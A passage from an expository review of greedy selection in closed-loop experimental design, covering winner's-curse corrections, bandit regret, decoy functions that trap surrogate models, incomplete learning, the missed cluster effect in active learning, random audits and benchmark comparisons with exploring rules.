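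Weighting corrects for sampling, but choosing the highest corrected estimate creates a new upward bias. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a method for valid inference about a selected winner. Another option is to shrink every estimate toward the overall average, which works best with many designs but can underestimate a design that really is much better than the rest. Berman and colleagues compared such corrections on experiments without adaptive sampling and found that none was best in every case. Leaving the estimate uncorrected worked best when one option was far better than the other. When the two were similar, the least biased method was to split the data, pick the winner on one half and estimate its value on the other, then swap the halves and average the results.

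All these corrections need measurements of the design itself. If the surrogate underestimates a design and the loop never measures it, there is only the surrogate's prediction, with no result to reweight or repeat.

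## When does a loop without exploration get stuck for good?

Suppose a laboratory has two catalysts, one that works in 90% of trials and one that works in 50%, and does not know which is which. It tries each once, then selects greedily, always using the one with the higher average result so far. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the better catalyst fails its only trial and the worse one works. The better catalyst then has an average of 0. The worse one has already succeeded once, so its average can fall toward 50% but never to 0, and the laboratory never tries the better catalyst again.

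Each later round of such a campaign has a regret of 0.4, so the average campaign loses 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 successes per round to this early result. Over 1,000 rounds, about one campaign in twenty loses 400 successes, which makes the average loss 20. The full average is somewhat higher because campaigns can get stuck in the same way after other early results, such as a failure of both catalysts.

Regret is *linear* when it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and *sublinear* when the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Sublinear regret is the usual minimum standard for a rule that learns as it goes, and the two-catalyst loop does not meet it.

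More testing at the start makes the trap rarer. If the laboratory tries each catalyst three times, the chance that the better one fails every time and the worse one always works is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that any finite schedule of tests set in advance and followed by greedy selection has linear regret for some success rates.

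Regularization, which pulls early estimates toward a middle value, also helps. Suppose the laboratory starts each catalyst's record with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After the unlucky start, the better catalyst has an average of 1/3 instead of 0, and the worse one has 2/3. The worse catalyst's average now has a 24% chance of ever falling to 1/3, at which point the better one could be chosen again. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) examines rules of this kind. It also notes that greedy selection loses heavily only in the campaigns that get stuck, while a rule that explores spends rounds on exploratory tests in every campaign. The greedy rule can therefore perform better over a limited number of rounds.

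A loop can still get stuck for good when users explore a little out of self-interest. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a chain of users who see all earlier results. Each user makes a fixed number of choices between two options, with a small penalty per try, and then hands over to the next. Users may test an option early in their turn to choose better later in it. But for any fixed turn length, there is a positive probability that the users give up on the better option after a limited number of tries, and average regret grows linearly.

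### Decoys

In the catalyst example, testing one option gives no information about the other. A surrogate carries information from one design to another, so results from other designs sometimes correct an estimate that is too low and get the loop unstuck. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the conditions under which this happens.

The setting has $K$ designs and a finite list of functions, including the true one, that each give every design a value between 0 and 1. Measurements have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. In each round, the loop takes as its surrogate the function with the smallest squared error on all the data so far, then measures the design with the highest value under that function. The surrogate therefore has the right form from the start, which is seldom so in practice, and the loop only has to identify the true function.

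Let $f^*$ be the true function and $a^*$ the best design. A decoy is another function on the list, $f_{\text{dec}}$, whose own best design $a_{\text{dec}}$ satisfies

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*).$$

So the decoy recommends an inferior design and predicts that design's value correctly. The smallest case needs only two designs and two functions.

| | Design A | Design B |
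|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Function 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Function 2 is a decoy for function 1. If function 1 is true and the surrogate settles on function 2, the loop measures A. Both functions predict 0.5 at A, so no number of measurements there can distinguish them, and the loop never measures B again.

With the same two functions, the loop can underrate B forever, but it can't overrate B forever. If function 2 is true and the surrogate settles on function 1, it overrates B, so the loop measures B, where the two functions disagree. The results average about 0.2, and the surrogate switches to function 2.

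Noisier measurements make the mistake more common. After one measurement of each design, the surrogate picks function 2 if B's result is below 0.55, halfway between the two predictions. If B's true value is 0.9, this happens in 36% of campaigns with a noise of 1, but in only about one in 4,300 with a noise of 0.1.

The earlier example with five designs also ended on a decoy, with the surrogate right about C and wrong about D.

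Slivkins and colleagues call a problem *self-identifiable* if it has no decoy. Equivalently, anyone who knows the list of possible functions and learns the exact value of any inferior design can tell that this design is not the best. For example, if the researchers know that A and B are worth 1.4 together, finding that A is worth 0.5 reveals that B is worth 0.9. The straight-line surrogate in the earlier example recovered from its underestimate of D for a similar reason, because one new result was enough to fix the whole line.

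### When greedy selection succeeds and when it fails

Slivkins and colleagues prove that, in this setting, whether the loop can get stuck for good depends only on whether a decoy exists. Let the gap $\Gamma(f)$ be the smallest nonzero difference, at any design, between $f$ and another function on the list, and let $T_0$ be the number of initial measurements.

If there is no decoy, the expected total regret $R(t)$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

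$$E[R(t)] \;\le\; T_0 + \left(\frac{K}{\Gamma(f^*)}\right)^{2} O(\log t).$$

The logarithm grows so slowly that the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. This holds whatever the initial data.

If there is a decoy, and the laboratory starts with one measurement of each design, then with some probability $p_{\text{dec}} > 0$ greedy selection measures $a_{\text{dec}}$ in every later round. The regret is then linear:

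$$E[R(t)] \;\ge\; (t-T_0)\; p_{\text{dec}}\,\bigl(f^*(a^*) - f^*(a_{\text{dec}})\bigr), \qquad p_{\text{dec}} \ge e^{-O(K/\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})^2)}.$$

The proof of failure combines two chance events. First, the initial result for every design other than $a_{\text{dec}}$ lands within half a gap of the decoy's prediction. Second, in every later round, the running average for $a_{\text{dec}}$ stays within half a gap of its true value, which the decoy predicts correctly. While both hold, no other function on the list fits any design's average better than the decoy does, so the surrogate keeps the decoy and the loop keeps measuring $a_{\text{dec}}$. Under normal noise, each event has positive probability, and the two are independent because they concern different designs.

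To prove that the loop succeeds when there is no decoy, suppose it has measured an inferior design many times. The average result is then close to the truth, so any function that is wrong about this design has a large squared error. The true function's error stays small, so the function that fits best must also be right about this design. Without a decoy, every function that is right about the design ranks another design higher, so greedy selection stops choosing the inferior one.

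This success owes little to greedy selection itself. Slivkins and colleagues show that, without decoys, regret is sublinear for any rule that avoids designs it has already identified, with high confidence, as inferior. (Rules that allow for uncertainty have failures of their own, and expected improvement, a popular one, can fail to converge when its surrogate is too confident.)

The failure theorem is much weaker as a guide to how often campaigns get stuck. The probability it guarantees can be tiny. If the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1, ten designs and a gap of 0.1 would give $e^{-1000}$. The true probability may be far higher. For the two-design decoy above, the same formula would give less than 2%, but the actual probability is at least 36%. The theorem shows that some campaigns never recover, but measuring how much a typical campaign loses requires benchmarks.

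Most surrogates are also chosen from infinitely many functions. Slivkins and colleagues prove a partial version of the result for this case when the set of designs is finite and every function sufficiently close to the decoy is also possible. The surrogate may then keep changing slightly with every new result, while the design it recommends stays the same.

### Most common structures have decoys

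Assuming a simple pattern across designs does not usually rule out decoys. Slivkins and colleagues examined three common kinds of structure, rounded to finite grids, and found that almost all true functions in each had decoys.

A linear surrogate gives the simplest example of a loop that gets stuck. Suppose a recipe has two additives, each at a high dose (+1) or a low dose (−1), and its true value is $0.6x_1 + 0.2x_2$. The best recipe uses both at the high dose and is worth 0.8. The decoy function $0.3x_1 - 0.1x_2$ is highest for a high dose of the first additive and a low dose of the second. Both functions give that recipe a value of 0.4. Repeating it reveals only the difference between the two coefficients, which the decoy already has right. The repeated measurements therefore can't correct the decoy's prediction of 0.2 for the best recipe, which is worth 0.8.

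Curves can have decoys too, though some are almost harmless. If the true value of a dose $x$ is $0.8 - (x-0.5)^2$, the best dose is 0.5. The decoy $0.79 - (x-0.4)^2$ peaks at 0.4, where both curves equal 0.79. A loop that settles at 0.4 has linear regret, and so counts as a failure under the theorem, but loses only 0.01 per round. Slivkins and colleagues build decoys for higher-degree polynomials the same way, by shifting the true curve one step sideways and lowering it.

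*Lipschitz* functions are more flexible. Their only restriction is that the values of two designs cannot differ by more than the distance between the designs. Here almost any inferior design $a$ can be a trap, as long as its true value is above zero. The decoy is a cone with its peak at $a$,

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a') = \max\bigl(0,\; f^*(a) - \text{distance}(a,a')\bigr),$$

which falls away on all sides as steeply as the restriction allows. Measurements at $a$ are consistent with this cone even if a much better design exists far away. Flexible surrogates that learn mainly about nearby designs make a similar assumption, so this case is probably the closest to a blind spot in a real campaign.

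### What supplies the exploration when greedy selection works

Greedy selection does well in two well-studied settings, and in both, something other than the selection rule provides varied data.

One is a problem whose circumstances change from round to round. A doctor choosing between two drugs sees a different patient each time, and the better drug may depend on the patient. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that greedy selection between two options can achieve the best possible growth rate of regret here. Their result assumes that each drug's value is a linear function of the patient's characteristics $X$, and that the patients vary enough. Formally, there must be a constant $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that, for every direction $u$,

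$$\lambda_{\min}\Bigl(E\bigl[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf 1\{X^{\top}u \ge 0\}\bigr]\Bigr) \ge \lambda_0,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. In words, if a flat boundary through the origin splits the patients into two groups, the patients in each group must still differ from one another in every direction.

The doctor always prescribes the drug that looks better for the patient at hand, and which drug looks better varies from patient to patient. Both drugs therefore go to a varied set of people, and both estimates keep improving. The condition rules out cases in which one drug could look worse for everyone, because no patient would then receive it.

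Decoys explain the same result. Slivkins and colleagues show that with a linear model and varied enough circumstances, the results of any fixed way of choosing determine all the coefficients, so no wrong function can match all the results. Very small variations are enough in principle, but decoys can exist if the circumstances vary too little. Decoys are also common when the model is Lipschitz instead of linear, even with varied circumstances, because results for one patient then reveal little about dissimilar patients.

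The condition can be hard to check in advance, so Bastani and colleagues propose a rule called Greedy-First. It starts with greedy selection and tests whether its estimates are improving at the expected rate. If they are not, it switches to a rule that explores. When a campaign seeks one best catalyst under fixed conditions, the circumstances don't change, so their theorem gives little reason to expect greedy selection to succeed.

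The other favorable setting has many options nearly as good as the best. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, simulated options with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They tried each option once and then always chose the one with the highest observed average. This rule did better than several that explored deliberately, and a version restricted to a random subset of the options did best.

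Their argument depends on how unlikely it is for every good option to have bad luck. Take options that either succeed or fail, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. One option in twenty has a success rate of at least 0.95. Bayati and colleagues prove that the average result of such an option has at least a 20% chance of never falling to 0.9, however often the loop tries it. So each option drawn at random has at least a 1% chance of being both good and lucky enough to stay above 0.9. The chance that none of $k$ options is like this is at most

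$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.202)^k,$$

which is 92% for 8 options but only 5% for 300. If one such option exists, greedy selection cannot settle on anything worth less than 0.9, because the average of a worse option eventually drops below the lucky one's.

When a poor option's average falls, another option with a higher average is available, so the loop switches to it without any instruction to explore. Bayati and colleagues call this effect free exploration. Greedy selection may still permanently reject the best option after one bad result, but it does well because other options nearly as good remain. In an experiment where circumstances also varied, greedy selection did substantially worse with 8 options than with 300.

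*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) also finds that greedy selection performs well with many options, and recommends it for many practical problems of moderate length.

This good performance depends on two conditions that a design campaign may not meet. The rule must first explore by trying every option, or a random subset, before it selects greedily. Near-best options must also be common. The main theorem assumes that the share of options within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the top is proportional to $\epsilon$. Total regret over $T$ rounds can then grow as slowly as about $\sqrt{T}$ when each trial either succeeds or fails. If the share were proportional to $\epsilon^4$, regret would grow at least as fast as about $T^{0.8}$ under any rule. Greedy selection may therefore be safe when thousands of different molecules would serve almost equally well, but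 it is not safe in a search for one exceptional molecule.

### Incomplete learning in economics and statistics

Economists and statisticians found versions of this trap decades ago. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price, and found that such a seller may never identify the best price. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, credit him with the term *incomplete learning* for this finding. It can happen even if the seller values early profit more than later profit and follows the best possible policy for that preference. The expected benefit of further tests does not justify their cost, so Rothschild's seller, unlike the laboratory with two catalysts, is not making a mistake.

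Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example in which a seller is unsure which of two demand curves is true. At price $p$, a customer buys with probability $1.4 - 0.9p$ under the first and $0.8 - 0.3p$ under the second. The best prices are about 0.78 and 1.33, respectively. At a price of 1, both curves give a probability of 50%, so the seller cannot learn from sales at that price which curve is true. If the seller gives the second curve a probability of 2/3, a price of exactly 1 maximizes expected revenue. The seller then charges 1, learns nothing, and keeps charging 1, earning 6% to 8% less than the best price for the true curve would bring. The seller remains uncertain instead of settling on a wrong model. Harrison and colleagues show that pricing rules adjusted to avoid the uninformative price keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit,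 however many customers arrive.

*Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) studied the practice of repeatedly fitting a model by least squares and acting on the fit as if it were true. According to Keskin and Zeevi, earlier simulations had suggested that the estimates would eventually reach the true values. Lai and Robbins found a counterexample in which the chosen action can drift to the edge of its permitted range and stay there.

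Keskin and Zeevi show that even without limits on the range, the estimates can converge on a wrong value at which the chosen action yields no information. Small deliberate variations in the action prevent this, but similar random changes in the quantity being estimated do not necessarily do so. They also prove that without deliberate variations, a learner can still avoid getting stuck by basing each estimate on a suitably chosen window of recent data, so that old results do not keep the estimate at the wrong value.

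These learners end up in what game theorists call a *self-confirming equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). Each player acts optimally given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, but since nobody does, no player ever sees evidence of the error. A greedy loop caught by a decoy is a one-player version. Its surrogate correctly predicts the average result of the design it keeps measuring but is wrong about a design that the laboratory no longer tests.

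## Why do the loop's own accuracy checks not show what it has missed?

A loop caught by a decoy passes the natural check on a surrogate, which is to compare its predictions with new measurements. In the earlier example with five designs, the surrogate's errors on the design measured in each round are 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, which looks like successful learning. But in all five rounds, the surrogate's prediction for D, the best design, is 6 too low.

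The error the loop measures falls partly because retraining corrects the surrogate near the designs it has measured, and partly because the loop keeps choosing designs close to those. A falling error therefore doesn't show that the surrogate is accurate in regions the loop has not measured. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) shows that when a program selects the test points instead of drawing them uniformly at random, the plain average of the errors at those points is a biased estimate of the error over the whole pool. Using a second model to fill in the untested points also gave a biased estimate, because that model makes errors of its own.

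A fixed set of random test designs avoids this bias, but its average error can hide large errors in a small region. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the surrogate's typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.065. If it also underrates every design in a region containing 0.1% of all designs by 0.5, the error rises only to 0.067.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tracked this kind of error in a simulated closed loop with a known true optimum. Their acquisition rule was a version of expected improvement, which makes some allowance for uncertainty. On 4,096 fixed test designs, the error fell and then settled at 0.06 to 0.07 after about 15 of the 30 rounds. In the example run, the design that the final surrogate predicted to be best was still not the true optimum. That mismatch is weak evidence by itself, because the design was selected from 2,048 candidates that need not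 include the exact optimum, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how much worse its true value was.

### Stable predictions

Several rules for ending a campaign use stability as a sign of convergence. *Constrained multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization with automatic stop condition* (Zanjani Foumani and Bostanabad, 2025) stops the optimization when the surrogate's predicted optima have barely moved for several rounds. *Efficient Dynamic and Momentum Aperture Optimization for Lattice Design* (2025), a study of particle accelerators, compares the current predictions for the most promising settings with those from, for example, 50 rounds earlier. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) declares convergence when the best result has not improved by a set amount within a set share of the budget.

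All three rules would eventually stop the five-design loop at C. Stopping there would be sensible because more rounds of the same loop would cost money and change nothing. But the rules don't show whether different measurements would have changed the answer. A rule based on regret could show this, but calculating regret requires knowing the optimum, which is unknown. *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) calls the stopping problem an open question and notes that the most common practice is to spend a fixed budget.

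### An overlooked region

Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment to test what it takes to correct a stable error. They built a five-dimensional problem with three good regions. Region A is broad and easy to find, with a peak of about 0.7. Region B is narrow and remote, with a peak of 1.0, and region C peaks at about 0.9. B averages 0.73 over a fixed neighborhood, compared with 0.67 for A. Each run measured 32 starting designs and then 10 more in each of 30 rounds, for a total of 332.

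One of the 20 runs found C, and Zhang and colleagues excluded that run. In the other 19, the loop found nothing better than A, and the surrogate ranked A above B. They kept only runs with this error, in a landscape they had designed to produce it, so 19 out of 19 is not an estimate of how often real campaigns go wrong.

They then added a few noise-free measurements to each run's data, retrained the surrogate, and counted the runs in which it now ranked B above A.

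| Where the new measurements were | 1 added | 2 added | 5 added | 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random locations | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Near B | 13 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| At B's exact center first | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

A few measurements in the right place had more effect than the 332 the loop had chosen. The correction was also local. The surrogate's ranking improved but its error on held-out designs did not, so someone watching only that error might have missed the correction too.

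For comparison, Zhang and colleagues defined a second landscape that fits the same 332 locations and results, but in which A really is better than B. The surrogate ranks A first there too, and this time it is correct. Since the data are the same in both cases, any score calculated from the surrogate and its data alone must also be the same, so it cannot show which landscape is the real one. Such scores include the surrogate's stability, its stated confidence and *cross-validation*, which predicts some of the measurements from the others.

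The experimenters already knew where B was and which two regions to compare. Zhang and colleagues say that their method does not discover unknown errors. The main difficulty in a real campaign is knowing where to put those five measurements.

### The missed cluster effect

Researchers in *active learning* met this problem in the 2000s. An active learner trains a classifier with few labels by choosing which examples a person should label, usually the ones it is least sure about. Its goal is an accurate classifier rather than one best design, but it also chooses its own training data. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, found that the resulting bias makes it hard to tell whether the classifier has learned a category at all. They gave evidence that no general and efficient fix exists.

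The same researchers named the problem the *missed cluster effect*. If relevant documents form several separate clusters, the learner may refine its boundary around one and never request labels for documents in the others. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007) reported in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* that about a third of the relevant documents in a collection of Reuters news stories were in missed clusters after 100 rounds.

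Their results also show that checking precision does not reveal missed documents. *Precision* is the share of documents flagged as relevant that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant documents that the classifier flags. In one category, precision after 200 rounds was 100% and recall was 6%, so anyone who checked only the flagged documents would have found no mistakes. Some of the low recall may be due to the difficulty of the category, but in another category, training on all the labels gave a recall of 77%, compared with 54% for active learning.

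*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example in which the learner never recovers. The data lie in four groups along a line, and the classifier must choose one cutoff, labeling everything to its left negative and everything to its right positive.

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | negative |
| 2 | 5% | positive |
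| 3 | 5% | left half negative, right half positive |
| 4 | 45% | positive |

A few random initial labels will often all come from the two large groups. With five labels, the chance is 59%. The first cutoff then falls somewhere in group 3, and the learner requests the label of the nearest point, which is also in group 3. Every later request also falls in group 3, so the cutoff settles in the middle of that group. This puts all of group 2 on the wrong side, an error of 5%. A cutoff between groups 1 and 2 would have misclassified only half of group 3, an error of 2.5%.

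More labels don't help, because none of them comes from group 2. The final cutoff also classifies every labeled point correctly, so the learner's error on its own data is zero.

A classifier's confidence does not reveal what it has missed either. Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, trained classifiers to recognize two kinds of names in text, one common and one rare, from starting data that contained neither. One classifier labeled over 4,000 words before it detected the rare kind, and until then it was highly confident in its wrong answers. It then selected a few rare names by accident, because it was uncertain whether they were common ones, and learned quickly from them. If the researchers had stopped earlier, the classifier would have scored well on the common names without having learned the rare ones at all.

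When Tomanek and colleagues labeled whole sentences in text where both kinds of names occur together, the problem largely disappeared, because the rare names were labeled along with the common ones. But *DEUCE* (2025) still describes ensuring a variety of classes as an open question for learners that start with no labels.

### Why reweighting cannot fill a blind spot

*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that inverse propensity weighting, the correction for uneven sampling described earlier, undoes the bias exactly when selection is random with known probabilities. It also requires that every design under evaluation had some chance of selection, a condition statisticians call *positivity*, or full support.

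Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, work out what happens without it. Consider a plan that will use each design $d$ with probability $\pi(d)$, let $v(d)$ be the design's true value, and let $U$ be the set of designs the loop had no chance of selecting. The reweighted estimate of the plan's value then has a bias of

$$-\sum_{d \in U} \pi(d)\, v(d).$$

The estimate for the plan of always using D has a bias of $-v(D)$, so it is 0 whether D is worth 10 or 1,000. If the values are costs, written as negative numbers, an estimate of 0 makes an untested design look perfect. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that if some plan relies entirely on untested designs, choosing the plan with the best reweighted estimate can lose up to the whole range of possible values, even with unlimited data.

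One way around this is to use the surrogate's predictions for the untested designs, but Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, notes that the bias then depends on the surrogate's error on those designs, which is the error we want to measure. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) similarly points out that when an algorithm never observes outcomes for a group of people, anything it learns about them is extrapolation. Lenders, for example, never see whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

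### Random audits

Positivity is easy to restore if the laboratory sets aside some tests for designs drawn at random from the whole space. How many it needs depends on the share of designs in the region it hopes to find. If the share is $q$, all of $n$ independent random tests miss the region with probability $(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must be at most 0.05, so

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{q}.$$

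| Share of designs in the region | Tests for a 50% chance of a hit | Tests for a 95% chance | Time for a 95% chance, at 100 tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | under a day |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 30 days |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 300 days |
| One in a million | 693,147 | 2,995,731 | 82 years |

For a region holding 1% of the designs, 299 tests are enough whether there are a hundred thousand designs or sixty million. But 1% of the sixty million catalyst recipes is 600,000. A family of 60,000 excellent recipes would be only 0.1% of the space, and 299 random tests would miss it 74% of the time. A random audit is therefore good for finding large blind spots but poor for finding the rare, exceptional design that many campaigns are looking for.

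A hit is also only one measurement. If the result is far above the surrogate's prediction, the surrogate has probably underrated the region, but noise can also cause such a gap. Suppose the laboratory flags every result more than two standard deviations of noise above its prediction. Even if all the predictions were exactly right, about seven of 299 results would be flagged by chance, so the laboratory should repeat those tests before acting on them. A genuine hit may still lie on the edge of the region and be worse than the best design already known. The laboratory cannot tell from it how good the region's best design is or whether other regions like it exist. A hit also does not always change the surrogate's ranking. In the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, one measurement near B failed to change it in 6 of the 19 runs.

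Known structure can reduce the number of tests an audit needs. Dasgupta and Hsu group unlabeled data by similarity, draw random points from each group, and split any group whose labels turn out to be mixed. If designs fell into 100 equally large families, testing one from each would reach every family in 100 tests, whereas random testing would need 299 for a 95% chance of reaching a particular family. This helps only if good designs resemble each other in ways visible before measurement.

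### Warning signs without ground truth

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, looked for such signs in *neural samplers*, models trained to generate a system's states in the proportions given by a known formula. A sampler can miss some of the formula's peaks entirely. In one case, a sampler scored 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of health while missing 87% of what it should have covered. The score was calculated from the sampler's own output, so it measured only how well the sampler fitted the peaks it had found.

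Xu instead proposes searching for peaks from many random starting points and checking whether the search still finds new ones. The result is suspect if quadrupling the number of starts raises the number of peaks, or their total weight, by 10% or more. It is also suspect if peaks reached from only one start hold 5% or more of the weight, since peaks found only once suggest that others remain unfound. Of 60 test configurations, 16 passed this check, and the estimates for 15 of those were accurate to within 0.01.

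The check can itself miss peaks. In one failure, 32 starts found the same four of eight peaks that 8 starts had found, so nothing seemed to be missing. If one start has probability $\alpha$ of reaching a peak, $R$ starts all miss it with probability $(1-\alpha)^R$, the same formula as for the random audit. Xu also proves that no finite number of queries can certify that nothing is missing, because a narrow peak could always lie between the queried points.

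Applying the idea to a closed loop takes more work. Xu's searches query the true formula, which is easy to evaluate. In a laboratory, the surrogate is easier to query than the real system, but searching it from new starting points reveals only the surrogate's own peaks. The equivalent test is to rerun the whole campaign from different starting data. If two campaigns end at designs of clearly different value, at least one got stuck. Gramacy's 100 greedy runs, which ended in three or four different places, would have revealed this problem.

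Agreement between campaigns is much weaker evidence. *ARES-LSHADE* (2026) tested an optimizer on standard problems with known answers. On one problem, 31 independent runs all reached the same wrong answer, which missed the best value by exactly 5.0.

Researchers can also track coverage, which is how much of the space the loop has measured. *Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2026) treats coverage as separate from accuracy, because a loop can reduce its error quickly by concentrating on a narrow region while missing much of the variety in a sample. Researchers can calculate a point's distance from the nearest measurement without knowing the true values, but with many variables this check flags almost every point as far from the data. In Zhang and colleagues' five-dimensional problem, where each variable runs from 0 to 1, more than 98%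 of the space is over 0.1 from the nearest of the 332 measurements.

Something other than distance therefore has to suggest where to look. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) has a language model run the campaign and instructs it not to treat a stall in the best result as a reason to stop. The model should instead use prior knowledge or a pattern in the results so far to name an under-explored region, and then test it.

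## How much does greedy selection lose in practice?

Researchers can measure the loss only on problems where they know the answer, at least approximately. They run the same campaign many times, changing only the acquisition rule, and compare what each rule found. Greedy selection usually does far better than random testing. Compared with rules that explore, it ranges from clearly worse to slightly better, depending on the problem, the starting data and the performance measure.

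### Thirty-two measurements on artificial problems

In *Online Surrogate Repair*, Feng, Torr and Andreis (2026) studied how best to use a few measurements to correct a surrogate. Their problems are fixed formulas with many variables, so they could calculate the true value of any design.

In the first experiment, the surrogate started with 100 or 1,000 measured designs, and a rule chose 32 more to measure, one at a time. Feng and colleagues then compared the true value of the design that the surrogate rated highest with that of the best design known. They express the difference, called regret, as a fraction of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of all values. Before the extra measurements, regret averaged 0.97, so the design that the surrogate rated highest was far worse than the best one.

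Greedy selection cut this regret by 0.387. An optimistic rule, which ranks designs by the 90th percentile of the surrogate's prediction for each, cut it by 0.424. Testing designs at random cut it by only 0.052, and testing those with the most uncertain predictions cut it by 0.063. The last two rules improved the surrogate's average accuracy the most, but few of their tests fell where the surrogate was misleading the optimizer.

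Greedy selection achieved 91% of the optimistic rule's gain and did better than that rule in one of the four combinations of surrogate and starting data. The task suits greedy selection because the surrogate initially overestimated the candidates it ranked highest, and measuring the top-ranked candidate is the most direct way to reveal an overestimate.

The second experiment tested the same rules in a full search. A language model proposed designs over 200 rounds, guided by a surrogate that had started with 1,000 measured designs. At 32 evenly spaced rounds, the rule being tested picked one design from everything proposed so far, and the surrogate learned its true value. The score was the regret of the best measured design, averaged over 20 problems.

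| Rule | Cut in regret, surrogate alone | Final regret in the full search (95% interval) | Distance between successive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 0.387 | 0.098 (0.070–0.126) | 0.08 |
| Optimistic rule | 0.424 | 0.060 (0.034–0.089) | 0.19 |
| Expected improvement | 0.409 | 0.055 (0.030–0.084) | 0.36 |
| No new measurements | 0 | 0.143 (0.116–0.173) | – |

The distances are fractions of the average distance between two starting designs. Expected improvement ranks designs by their expected gain over the best result so far.

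Here greedy selection removed about a third of the regret, and expected improvement removed about three fifths. The two intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain with 20 problems. On the same problems, expected improvement reached a regret of 0.092 with 8 measurements, about the same as greedy selection reached with 32.

The typical greedy campaign on these problems had higher regret than the typical campaign using expected improvement, so a few badly stuck campaigns don't seem to explain greedy selection's higher average. Its median regret was 0.093, close to its mean, while the median for expected improvement was 0.039.

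Judging by the distances, one reason may be that greedy selection kept measuring close variants of its last choice. It beat its own best result slightly more often than expected improvement did (6.1 times per problem, against 5.6), but by smaller amounts. Moving further is not enough by itself. A rule that aimed only to cover the space took steps of 0.92 and ended with a regret of 0.117, worse than greedy selection. Feng and colleagues treat these patterns as associations and do not claim that step size caused the differences.

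Another test, on crystal structures, used a more accurate simulation in place of the laboratory but did not include the greedy rule. The closest rule it included was to measure whatever the language model was proposing at the time. With ten measurements in each of 30 chemical systems, the best structure found this way scored 78 on average. A score of 100 means that a structure is exactly as stable as the known materials, and higher scores mean greater stability. Random picks from the earlier proposals scored 80, the optimistic rule 108 and expected improvement 128. This is only indirect evidence about greedy selection, because the language model's proposal may not be the design with the highest prediction.

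### Replayed drug projects

Company records allow a more realistic test. Mas, Filoche-Rommé and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the future of lead optimization*, replayed four past drug projects at Sanofi. In the largest, chemists had made and tested 1,015 compounds over six years to find one that blocks a blood-clotting protein. The replay began with the first 154 compounds. Each month, the compounds the chemists had made that month were added to the pool, and each acquisition rule chose half that number from the pool. Compounds it did not choose stayed available. By the end, each rule had selected 58% of all the compounds.

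Greedy selection found about 85% of the top 5% of compounds, a group of 51 ranked on potency, solubility and affinity for fat. Random selection and a rule that chose the compounds with the most uncertain predictions each found about 55%. A rule that multiplied each compound's predicted score by its distance from the nearest compound already chosen also found about 85%. In the top 1%, greedy selection found 90% and the distance-weighted rule found all 11 compounds, a difference of about one compound.

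Judged by hits alone, greedy selection lost almost nothing. The difference was larger when Mas and colleagues mapped the kinds of molecules each rule selected. Greedy selection missed whole regions that the distance-weighted rule covered. A stricter version, which preferred compounds closely resembling one already tested, missed promising compounds in at least two chemical families and found no more of the top 5% than random selection did. Many chemists similarly choose compounds that resemble their best ones so far. In the replay, this approach found every top compound in two families but missed other families completely, and it also scored about the same as random selection.

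Two of the other three projects gave similar results, but the remaining one, which had data from only 12 dates, did not. Mas and colleagues say the replays demonstrate their method but do not establish which rule is best.

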